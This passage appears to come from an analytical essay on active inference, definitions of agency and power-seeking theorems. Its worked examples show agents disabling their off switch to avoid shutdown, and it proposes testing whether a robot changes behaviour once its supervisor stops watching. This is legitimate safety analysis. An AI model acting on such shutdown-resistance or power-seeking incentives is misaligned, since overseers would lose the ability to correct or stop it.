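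As Levine notes, the translation covers only utilities that depend on observations alone and add up over time. Keeping a promise has value only if someone made the promise earlier, so an agent can't score it from the present observation alone unless that observation includes a record of the past. Preferred probabilities of zero also cause trouble, because $\ln 0$ is minus infinity. If a designer gives "someone gets hurt" a probability of zero, every policy with any chance of injury gets an infinitely bad score. If all policies carry some chance of injury, the agent can't rank them.

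How the agent uses the distribution also matters. *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution* (2020) describes a naive method in which the agent draws a goal at random from $g$ and then infers which action would lead to it. An agent that gave winning the lottery a preferred probability of 80 percent would spend 80 percent of its turns buying tickets, however poor the odds. Expected free energy avoids this by scoring each policy on its predicted outcomes, and buying a ticket almost always leads to losing.

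### Matching and maximising

Even where the translation works, the two kinds of agent can choose differently. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, with preferred probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and observations are unambiguous. One policy always produces the first outcome. The other produces the first outcome 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent.

| | First outcome for certain | 80/20 lottery |
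|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with $u = \ln g$ (higher is better) | −0.223 | −0.500 |
| Expected free energy (lower is better) | 0.223 | 0 |

The utility maximiser takes the certain outcome, since any chance of the second outcome lowers the average utility. The active-inference agent takes the lottery because it matches the preferred distribution exactly. This reduces the risk term to zero, and risk is the only term left when observations are unambiguous.

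Under the version of the score that subtracts information gain, the lottery's expected surprise and information gain are both 0.500 nats. The agent won't know which outcome it has until it looks, and it gets credit for finding out, even though it created the uncertainty by choosing the lottery.

The agent matches its forecast to $g$ at each step, rather than producing outcomes in the right proportions over time. A plan to bring about the first outcome four times and then the second once scores 2.502 over the five steps. Choosing the first outcome every time scores 1.116, and choosing the lottery every time scores 0. Without a lottery, both agents rank the certain first outcome above the certain second one, but a program that samples its policy with $\gamma = 1$ still chooses the second outcome 20 percent of the time.

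Some agents may have good reason to spread their outcomes like this. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* mentions conserving resources and distributing goods among others. But a designer could produce this behaviour by accident. If she gives "someone gets hurt" a preferred probability of 1 percent, intending that it should hardly ever happen, the agent's ideal is a world in which someone gets hurt 1 percent of the time. The agent scores perfect safety 0.010 nats worse than that ideal, which is a small penalty for preventing every injury.

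The two kinds of agent become more alike as preferences sharpen. The table below gives the expected free energy of the same two policies as the preferred distribution becomes more concentrated.

| Preferred probabilities | First outcome for certain | 80/20 lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.223 | 0 | Lottery |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.044 | Lottery |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.429 | Certain outcome |

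The choice changes when the first preferred probability passes about 0.924. In general, with unambiguous observations and $g$ built from a utility $u$ as above,

$$G(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(o \mid \pi)}[u(o)] - \mathrm{H}[Q(o \mid \pi)] + \text{constant}.$$

The agent therefore maximises expected utility plus a bonus for varied outcomes, which is the entropy of the outcomes multiplied by $1/\beta$. With $n$ possible outcomes, the entropy can't exceed $\ln n$, so the agent gives up at most $(\ln n)/\beta$ of expected utility in a single step. With ten outcomes and $\beta = 100$, this limit is 0.023 units.

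Matching is unreliable protection against single-minded behaviour. A designer who wants a robot to deliver parcels reliably will give successful delivery a preferred probability close to 1, and the robot will then behave almost exactly like a utility maximiser.

### Preferences learned from experience

A designer can write the preferred distribution by hand, or fit it to records of good behaviour and then freeze it. The agent's goal is equally fixed either way. An agent that keeps learning its preferences while it acts is a harder case for the fourth condition.

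*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) treats preferences as part of the world model. In its formula, the preferred distribution is what the model predicts about the world from the data so far, before accounting for the agent's future actions. New data can therefore change the agent's preferences by changing that prediction.

Junker and colleagues describe 2021 simulations by Sajid and others in which an agent first explores its surroundings and then learns preferences by counting what it observes. It comes to prefer the outcomes it meets most often. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to have spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that she must love it. When the simulated agent met obstacles more often than its target, it learned to seek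 out obstacles.

Suppose such an agent starts with a count of one for each of two outcomes, then meets an obstacle 30 times and its target 10 times. Its preferred probabilities become 31/42 (about 74 percent) for the obstacle and 11/42 (about 26 percent) for the target. Because it now favours obstacles, it will tend to meet more of them and raise that count further. To reverse the preference, it would have to meet the target more than 20 times in a row. After 4,000 meetings in the same proportions, it would have to do so more than 2,000 times in a row.

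Preferences learned this way are easy to change at first and become rigid later. The fourth condition requires only that a goal last as long as the plan that serves it, and this agent's preference usually would. Even after 40 meetings, a ten-step plan that reached the target at every step would lower the preferred probability of obstacles only from 74 to 60 percent. The agent could therefore hold a stable goal that its designer never chose and that depends on its early experience.

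Junker and colleagues raise a deeper problem. If the same observations update beliefs and preferences by the same rule, the two will converge, and the agent will come to want whatever it expects. Preferences were called desires because they differed from beliefs, and that reason would no longer apply. Such an agent would have little reason to improve its situation, though it might still act to restore its usual situation after a change. Junker and colleagues conclude that learning what is valuable probably needs a separate rule, as in reinforcement learning.

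### How much the design guarantees

Any agent that chooses policies by expected free energy meets the third condition by construction if its preferred distribution $g$ gives some outcomes higher probability than others. The agent scores each policy by comparing its predicted consequences with the preferred ones, and acts on the result. If $g$ gives every outcome the same probability, expected surprise is the same for every policy, and the agent chooses by curiosity alone. A system that only fulfils precise predictions through reflexes doesn't meet the condition either, because it never compares courses of action.

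The fourth condition depends on how the designer treats $g$. If she stores it separately and never updates it, the goal stays the same as the agent learns about the world, so this condition is also met by construction. If the agent learns its preferences, someone has to check how fast they change relative to the length of its plans. For a described system such as the stone or the bacterium, the free energy principle guarantees neither condition, because the preferred distribution may be only an observer's record of where the system tends to be.

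Even an agent as simple as the two-action chooser meets both conditions by construction. It compares its options with a fixed preferred distribution, acts once and stops, so its goal has no time to change.

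## What separates an agent from a thermostat

The two-action chooser is barely more complicated than a thermostat, and a thermostat is easily described in the language of active inference. The setting on the dial counts as its prediction, and when the room is colder than predicted, the thermostat turns on the heater and the error shrinks. Levine puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agency, below a chess engine and a human, and asks what increases along the scale. Four of the answers researchers have proposed are specific enough to apply to the same cases: a thermostat, a bacterium that swims towards sugar, a chess program and a built active-inference agent.

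### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if it knew that its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on the same idea, which concerns what a system does and leaves aside whether it feels anything.

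Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time instead, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse slips 75 percent of the time, heading right succeeds only 30 percent of the time. A mouse that has learned of the change should head left. If both change, it should keep heading right.

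Levine's thermostat, rewired to control an air conditioner instead of a heater, fails this test because it keeps cooling a cold room. Kenton and colleagues add that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. A bacterium may be similar. If sugar began to appear only next to poison, a single bacterium would probably keep swimming towards the sugar, although natural selection could change its descendants.

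Whether a chess program counts as an agent depends on how it works. A program that searches through future moves using stored rules will play differently if a programmer edits those rules, whereas a network that has learned to pick good moves without searching will usually go on playing ordinary chess until someone retrains it.

An agent built to use active inference can adapt if it keeps learning. Suppose it controls the same heater, sees the temperature clearly and strongly prefers the room to get warmer. The room warmed in nine of the ten past readings taken after the agent switched the heater on. With the heater off, the room warms 30 percent of the time. After the rewiring, the room cools every time the agent chooses "on". After $n$ such readings, the agent's estimate of the probability that "on" will warm the room is $9/(10+n)$. This falls below 30 percent at the 21st reading, and the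 agent then leaves the switch off. If it had begun with 1,000 readings in the same proportions, it would have needed 2,001 new readings to make that change.

If the designer had frozen the table, the agent would do no better than the thermostat until an engineer corrected the entry for "on".

This test can also distinguish influence a system merely happens to have from influence its policy is adapted to exert. Kenton and colleagues consider a recommender system that chooses content to maximise predicted clicks, using a model of each user's original opinions. If engineers built the click predictor from data on past users, a change in how people react to the content would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. The system may therefore be influencing users' opinions in a goal-directed way, although an earlier analysis had concluded that such a system has no incentive to change them.

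*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that shares two authors with the first, raises the main objection. The method needs someone to label certain variables in advance as "mechanisms", the settings that determine how other variables behave. It finds an agent in the mouse's world if the modeller includes these variables, but not if she leaves them out. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer, which works better for a clear case like the rock than for intermediate cases.

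### Whether a goal explains the behaviour better than a rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. One treats the system as a device that follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and the other treats it as an agent that pursues a goal, perhaps with mistakes. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes's rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}.$$

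The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon was a possible goal. The possible devices were rules that choose the next move based on the last move and the contents of the square ahead. The table gives the surprise of each path under each description, in nats, and a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As a device | As an agent |
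|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A system that takes a long detour to reach a balloon still counts as an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by following a simple rule. If the system turns to another balloon instead, it counts as an agent only if the observer allows for changes of goal.

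Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the setting". The bacterium is similar, because "keep going while the sugar is increasing" is about as short as "get to the sugar". A chess program is much easier to describe by its goal. Orseau and colleagues make this point about the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is a few words. So a frozen network can count as an agent by this standard, even though it would generally fail the test of adaptation.

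Kenton and colleagues object that this method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The method is also less informative when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because even a plain list of them is short.

MacDermott and colleagues turn a related idea into a score. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility $U$ than by assuming that it chooses at random:

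$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{n}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $n$ is the number of available actions. $\pi_\beta$ is the most random policy that achieves a given level of success at $U$, and $\beta$ sets that level. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19 nats, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. No system can score above 0 for an outcome it can't affect.

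To score the thermostat, we can treat each hour as a separate choice between on and off. In a normal house it always makes the choice that brings the room closer to the setting, so it gets the maximum score of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats an hour. After the rewiring it always makes the worse choice but still gets 0.69, because missing a target every time is as unlikely to happen by accident as hitting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score, which would be −0.69 for the rewired thermostat.

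A chess player who always found the best of 30 possible moves would score 3.4 nats a move, or 136 over a 40-move game. The thermostat would pass that total in just over eight days. The score measures the amount of evidence that a system pursues a goal, and a simple system can produce a lot of it. An implemented active-inference agent may score lower per choice than the thermostat, because it sometimes gives up preferred outcomes to gain information.

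Choosing which goal to test is harder. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues scored policies that were optimal for reaching a target area on a grid. When they enlarged the area from one square to three, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies could reach the larger target by luck. When an algorithm instead searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policies were heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal explained them better than the one they had been optimised for.

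*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes from problems like this that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one example, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves, so wandering at random is a perfect strategy for reaching the hole. The paper's more serious objection is that it's unclear how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

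Further tests can often separate such goals. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" fit a thermostat's behaviour equally well until someone puts a candle under the sensor. The room then goes cold, which rules out the first goal. But no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative. MacDermott and colleagues similarly concede that a utility can predict a system well in familiar surroundings but fail elsewhere, so they suggest combining their score with the kind of interventions that Kenton and colleagues use.

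### Keeping oneself in existence

Enactive theories of mind start from a living body's efforts to stay alive. On this view, a thermostat could pass every test so far and still not be an agent. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) set three conditions. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be a source of activity rather than only undergo events, and regulate that activity by norms, so that it can succeed or fail. Its activity must also help to sustain it. They find that even very simple protocells can qualify, and they allow for agents that are not alive.

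López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into stable behaviour, but that the norms behind their persistence have different origins. A bacterium qualifies as an agent because it builds and repairs its own membrane, and it will starve if it keeps swimming the wrong way. A thermostat does not qualify, since 20 degrees is the right temperature only because someone set the dial. A chess program and an artificial active-inference agent fail for the same reason. A programmer chose what counts as winning or wrote the preferred distribution, and neither program keeps its computer running.

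*Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), a more recent statement of the view, holds that goals take the place of equilibria in agents. This is a good reason not to treat the temperature a stone returns to as the stone's goal.

For assessing risk, however, the origin of a goal matters much less than what the system does with it. A program might run on computers that people power and repair, pursue a goal that its designer wrote, and still work out that it can't achieve that goal if someone switches it off. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition excludes this program but includes a bacterium that cannot plan. Self-maintenance may matter a lot for deciding what is alive or has moral status, but a dangerous planner could lack it. Being able to repair and power itself would make an AI harder to stop, but as an added competence rather than a requirement for agency.

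López-Díaz and Gershenson also think self-maintenance is not enough for agency. They reserve the term for systems that adjust their interactions with the environment in light of possible futures.

### Planning over futures that may never happen

Writers on the free energy principle have reached a similar view. After simulating a system that produces handwriting, Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their account of sentient behaviour is still incomplete. They then consider the probabilities of whole paths through time instead of states, which can include paths the system never takes.

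*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) uses paths to classify the systems, or "particles", to which the free energy principle applies. Active particles, unlike inert ones, have active variables. In ordinary active particles, these variables influence the internal ones directly, but in "strange" particles they do so only through their effects on what the particle senses. A strange particle's internal variables therefore have to carry information about its own actions as well as the outside world, and an observer can describe it as inferring what it is doing. Friston and colleagues say this gives strange particles "apparent autonomy or agency".

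"Apparent" is the right word, because this arrangement of influences doesn't require planning. In a simple thermostat, the heater switch affects the sensor only by warming the room, so the thermostat has the same arrangement as a strange particle. But it doesn't compare a future with the heater on to one with it off. An engineered active-inference agent does, and a chess program that searches does the equivalent with moves. A bacterium can find sugar by comparing the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago, which requires a short memory but no forecast.

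Some modern heating controllers plan. Suppose one uses a weather forecast and electricity prices to decide whether the heating should be on or off in each of the next 24 hours. There are about 16.8 million possible schedules, although a good program would not need to score them all. By this criterion the controller is an agent, even though most people would still call it a thermostat. That seems right. The example also shows that planning alone creates little danger, because the controller's model includes weather and prices but no people.

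Planning changes what can go wrong. A candle under the sensor can give an ordinary thermostat a false reading, but a planner that prefers certain sensor readings, and whose model includes candles, might light one to produce those readings.

The main weakness of the criterion is that training can build the results of planning into a system that no longer plans. AlphaGo's move-proposing network, for example, plays at a high level without searching. Someone who looked only for an explicit comparison of possible futures would conclude that this network isn't an agent, and might also dismiss a more general system that had acquired dangerous habits through such training.

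### Beliefs, desires and explanations

Wilson and colleagues define agency by three criteria, which they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that a person's reasons for acting can also be the causes of the action:

- **Intentionality.** The system bases its actions on its own mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
- **Rationality.** Its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world.
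- **Explainability.** An observer can explain its actions as caused by those mental states.

Their example is someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge because she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen. In a built active-inference agent, they identify belief with the posterior over hidden states and desire with the preferred distribution. The agent's degree of agency then depends on its empowerment, which they measure in a small maze.

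They say that rationality is "guaranteed given the agent's generative model". On this view, if an agent behaves oddly, its beliefs, preferences or assumptions are at fault, never how it decides. Part of this is true by definition. An agent whose table still lists the air conditioner as warming the room will run it while the room freezes, and still count as rational. Likewise, a chess program that always plays its highest-scoring move is guaranteed to be rational relative to its own scores. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any behaviour fits some perfect planner, so even the rewired thermostat is rational given a suitable model and goal.

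The guarantee is too strong as a claim about working programs. Wilson and colleagues allow for agents that use approximate beliefs because they have limited computing power. But a program may also abandon a policy that its model would have scored best, or choose a worse-scoring one because it samples its policy at random.

It is also doubtful that minimising expected free energy is always rational. Levine sets out John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. One axiom, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better. It follows that a lottery between two outcomes can't be better than both. But an active-inference agent whose preferred probabilities for two outcomes are 0.8 and 0.2 prefers an 80/20 lottery between them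 to getting either for certain. Some decision theorists reject independence, but doing so requires an argument that the generative model doesn't provide.

Wilson and colleagues also say these agents reduce uncertainty when doing so should improve their later performance. The two-action chooser is a counterexample, since it gives up a better outcome for information it can never use.

Explainability doesn't belong in a definition of agency if it means that an observer can explain what the system does. A thermostat is easier to explain than any person. A neural network might plan in a way that nobody can yet interpret, and under this definition it would become an agent once researchers could interpret it, even if the network itself hadn't changed. Levine treats how well people can understand an AI's internal workings as a separate property, which he calls legibility, and notes that current training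 methods often produce systems that lack it. A planner that nobody can interpret is more worrying than one that people can, so a definition that excluded it would leave out some of the most important cases for AI risk.

Davidson's own idea is more useful here. A belief and a desire explain an action only if they cause it, whether or not anyone can find them. Wilson and colleagues sometimes put their criterion this way too, as action causally traceable to internal states. On this reading, their criterion overlaps with the condition that a system choose its actions by comparing their predicted consequences with a goal, because a stored plan that doesn't affect behaviour would not count.

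### Which criteria track the five conditions

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Built active-inference agent | Conditions it helps to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts when its actions have different effects | No | Probably not | Yes, if it searches using stored rules | Yes, if its table changes | Predicting consequences, comparing them with a goal |
| A goal explains it better than a rule | Borderline | Borderline | Yes | Usually | Comparing consequences with a goal, keeping the goal fixed |
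| Maintains itself | No | Yes | No | No | None directly |
| Plans over possible futures | No | No | Yes, if it searches | Yes, up to its horizon | Predicting consequences, comparing them with a goal, planning horizon |

Adaptation and planning are the criteria that come closest to what the arguments about risk require, and each makes up for weaknesses in the other. An experimenter can test for adaptation from outside but has to inspect the program to look for planning. If a system passes the adaptation test but the experimenter finds no sign of planning, the experimenter may have missed something.

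A good fit between a system's behaviour and a goal is weaker evidence, because the system may be following a rule that produces the same actions. The fit also doesn't show that the goal stays fixed unless the same goal still predicts the behaviour after someone changes the circumstances.

Chai and Railton rate systems separately on representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy, instead of just classifying them as agents or non-agents. They use "autonomy" to mean operating without outside control, and they don't include self-maintenance in the list. Separate ratings suit risk assessment better than a single verdict, because a motion-sensitive light switch and a chess program can both act without supervision but differ in almost every other way.

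An experimenter can use the test of adaptation to check whether a system's model includes its overseers, which none of the four criteria tests on its own. She could tell a warehouse robot that its supervisor no longer checks the cameras, and see whether its behavior changes. If it does, the robot's policy depends on what the supervisor would notice. If it doesn't, the robot's model may have no variable for the supervisor, or the robot may have had nothing to gain from being unobserved.

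## Whether minimising expected free energy leads to seeking power and resisting shutdown

A robot whose model includes its supervisor might never act against her. The five conditions leave out incentives, which for an active-inference agent come from its expected free energy. If minimising expected free energy always favours gaining control and staying switched on, every such agent with a good enough model is a cause for concern. If it does so only with certain preferences or planning horizons, designers have more ways to reduce the risk.

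### Whether the two ideas are the same

In one argument from the AI alignment community, instrumental convergence is the same thing as minimising expected free energy. Active inference doesn't specify how many future steps an agent should include when it sums expected free energy. In this argument, the natural choice is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI might have no end. The sum over an endless future is infinite, so the agent can't minimise it outright, but it can keep improving by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. On this view, self-improvement and survival follow from the objective, whatever the agent prefers.

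The long horizon is an extra assumption, though. The two-action chooser minimises expected free energy over a single step, so self-improvement would not help it. Many examples in the literature also build survival into the preferences. An animal that prefers a body temperature of 37°C will act to stay alive, but a delivery robot's preferred distribution might cover only parcels. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that need not value survival for its own sake, so an animal that does value it is not evidence for the claim.

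Without these additions, the objective still contains one general motive, curiosity, which can favour avoiding shutdown because an agent that is switched off learns nothing. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) mentions that avoiding virtual death in Atari games helps even an agent trying only to satisfy its curiosity.

Whether curiosity leads an agent to resist shutdown can depend on how likely the shutdown is and what the agent has left to learn. Suppose an agent gives the same preferred probability to three observations: a red lamp, a green lamp and being off. It is about to find out the lamp's colour, which is equally likely to be red or green. If someone is certain to switch the agent off first, leaving the switch alone has an expected free energy of 1.099 nats and disabling it has 0.405, so the agent disables it. If the chance of shutdown is only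 50 percent, the figure for leaving the switch alone falls to 0.059, and the agent leaves it alone, because whether it will stay on is now something else to find out. The agent disables the switch only when the chance of shutdown is above about 77 percent. If it already knew the lamp's colour, even a certain shutdown would give it no reason to disable the switch.

*Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) reduces the usual list of instrumental goals to curiosity and empowerment. Empowerment is the largest amount of information an agent's actions can carry about its later observations. The paper puts resource acquisition under empowerment, self-preservation under both, and self-improvement under either. It assigns these labels in a table without deriving them, and Kapelko concedes that the underlying definition of agency has "rather weak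 formal grounds". Kapelko's objective also has a separate term for empowerment, which expected free energy lacks, so an agent that minimises expected free energy will seek empowerment only where that serves its preferences or its curiosity.

### Theorems about seeking power

The best-known mathematical case for power-seeking comes from reinforcement learning. Turner and colleagues study optimal agents that see the state of the world directly and receive a reward in each state. A discount factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The power of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

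$$\mathrm{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being there, which the agent can't control. If every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state in which the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

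Turner and colleagues study whether optimal agents tend to seek powerful states by taking any reward function and rearranging which states get which rewards. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or escape and get a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six orders and a fruit is best in the other four.

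The same reasoning applies to shutdown when an agent maximises its long-run average reward. If the agent could stay in some other state instead, avoiding a given shutdown state is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. The bias depends on the agent looking ahead. When $\lambda$ is 0, the agent considers only the reward in the next state, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, it has no tendency to choose a state that leads to more options.

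Even far-sighted agents don't always go to the state with the most power. In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can reach three final states from one position and only two of those three from another. The first position has more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the agent does better by going to the second for two-thirds of randomly drawn reward functions.

Turner and colleagues assume optimal behaviour, which real agents rarely achieve. Turner and Tadepalli show that a weaker property, retargetability, is enough for a similar result. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as swapping the rewards for two outcomes, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Any method that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes has this property when the larger of two sets of options contains copies of the smaller, but a program that always presses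 the same button lacks it. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of rewards can redirect it to the treasure in other rooms. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so will produce agents that more often seek power.

### Objections and a narrower version

Counting rearrangements doesn't show how likely each one is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges.

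In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that power can be useful to have without being rational to pursue, much as Carlsmith's example of the tempted employee suggests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) likewise challenges the inference that if a means is useful, agents will pursue it.

Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which options it would choose more often than chance. Gallow finds biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards having more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. For example, an agent that wants only to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by gathering resources first.

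The biases can also work in opposite directions. In a reply to a critic, Gallow notes that the agent is somewhat biased towards an early move that opens up many later plans, simply because there are more such plans. But Gallow adds that those plans tend to leave more to chance, which biases the agent against them, and doesn't know which bias would be stronger.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a narrower version of the thesis. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility in a decision tree, and they have more power when they can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. If one branch offers everything a second branch does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take the first. If the first branch extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it. Survival usually counts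 as power in this sense, because a living agent can get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what agents with unknown goals will do. Suppose an agent must choose between two branches, each with the same four possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one takes the first branch, which guarantees it an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome takes the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

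Tarsney expects the thesis to predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most expected-utility maximisers would find that tempting unless they already had good prospects or seeking power had serious downsides. The thesis would predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where nobody could get close to absolute power.

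### How far the theorems carry over

None of these results is about expected free energy, but part of the argument carries over. When observations are unambiguous, the score is the risk alone, and relabelling the outcomes in the predicted distribution $Q$ and the preferred distribution $g$ in the same way leaves it unchanged:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\phi Q\,\|\,\phi g\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q\,\|\,g\right],$$

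where $\phi$ is the relabelling. Suppose a single swap of labels turns every prospect available under shutdown into one that is available if the agent stays on. Then, for each preferred distribution that favours shutdown, making the same swap in $g$ produces one that favours staying on. This is the counting argument again, without expected utility.

The argument can fail when observations are ambiguous, because the agent also gives worse scores to states it can't observe clearly. If staying on leads to more ambiguous states than shutdown does, swapping the preferred probabilities may not be enough to change the agent's choice. Turner and Tadepalli also say they don't yet see how to apply their theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

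Uncertain outcomes cause a further difficulty. Suppose an agent can leave its off switch alone or disable it, and while the agent is on, it can get its task done or leave it undone. We can assign three preferred probabilities to "done", "undone" and "off" in six orders, and the table counts the orders in which the agent disables the switch.

| How the agent chooses | Shutdown certain if it leaves the switch | 50% chance of shutdown |
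|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with $u = \ln g$ | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Expected free energy, with 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Expected free energy, with 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

When preferences are mild and shutdown is uncertain, most preference orderings favour leaving the switch alone. This is because the agent matches the probabilities of outcomes to its preferences, as it did with the 80/20 lottery. With sharper preferences, the usual tendency to resist shutdown returns.

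Tarsney's strongest result also needs a qualification, because it assumes that an agent can always gain by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. An active-inference agent with unambiguous observations gains nothing more once its predictions match $g$. If its target is to complete the task 70 percent of the time, and it can already do so with the other two outcomes in their preferred proportions, it would gain nothing from absolute power. However, a designer who wants reliable work will set a much higher target. An agent that prefers success with a probability of 0.999999 would still gain 0.082 nats by raising its success rate to that level from 99 percent. Such an agent might therefore still benefit from extra control well after its performance satisfied its designer.

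Active inference strengthens the case for power-seeking because its agents seek information. Tarsney counts free information as a form of power, since an agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. An active-inference agent, like the two-action chooser, will give up preferred outcomes even for information it can't use, so it may acquire the means of control without having planned to use them.

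### From information to control in a T-maze

Wilson and colleagues test the link between information and control in a small simulated maze. The agent can go left, right, or down to a cue. Cheese is on one side and an electric shock on the other, and each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can observe cheese, shock, or, at the cue, a left or right arrow pointing towards the cheese. After going left or right, it sees the same thing at the next step whatever it does. It has two moves but plans only one step ahead.

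They measure the agent's control as empowerment,

$$\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t; O_{t+1}),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information in bits between the action and the next observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random.

| Agent's position | What its actions lead to | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Left and right both give cheese or shock at random; the cue gives an arrow | 1 bit |
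| In the trap | Every action gives the same observation | 0 bits |
| At the cue, having seen the arrow | Each action gives a different, known observation | 1.585 bits |

At the start, the agent has three actions but only two distinguishable effects, so its empowerment is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. After it sees the arrow, it can choose between cheese, shock and another look at the arrow, so its empowerment rises to $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. Going to the cue first also provides one bit of information about where the cheese is. Wilson and colleagues conclude that minimising free energy can increase an agent's empowerment even when its objective doesn't include empowerment.

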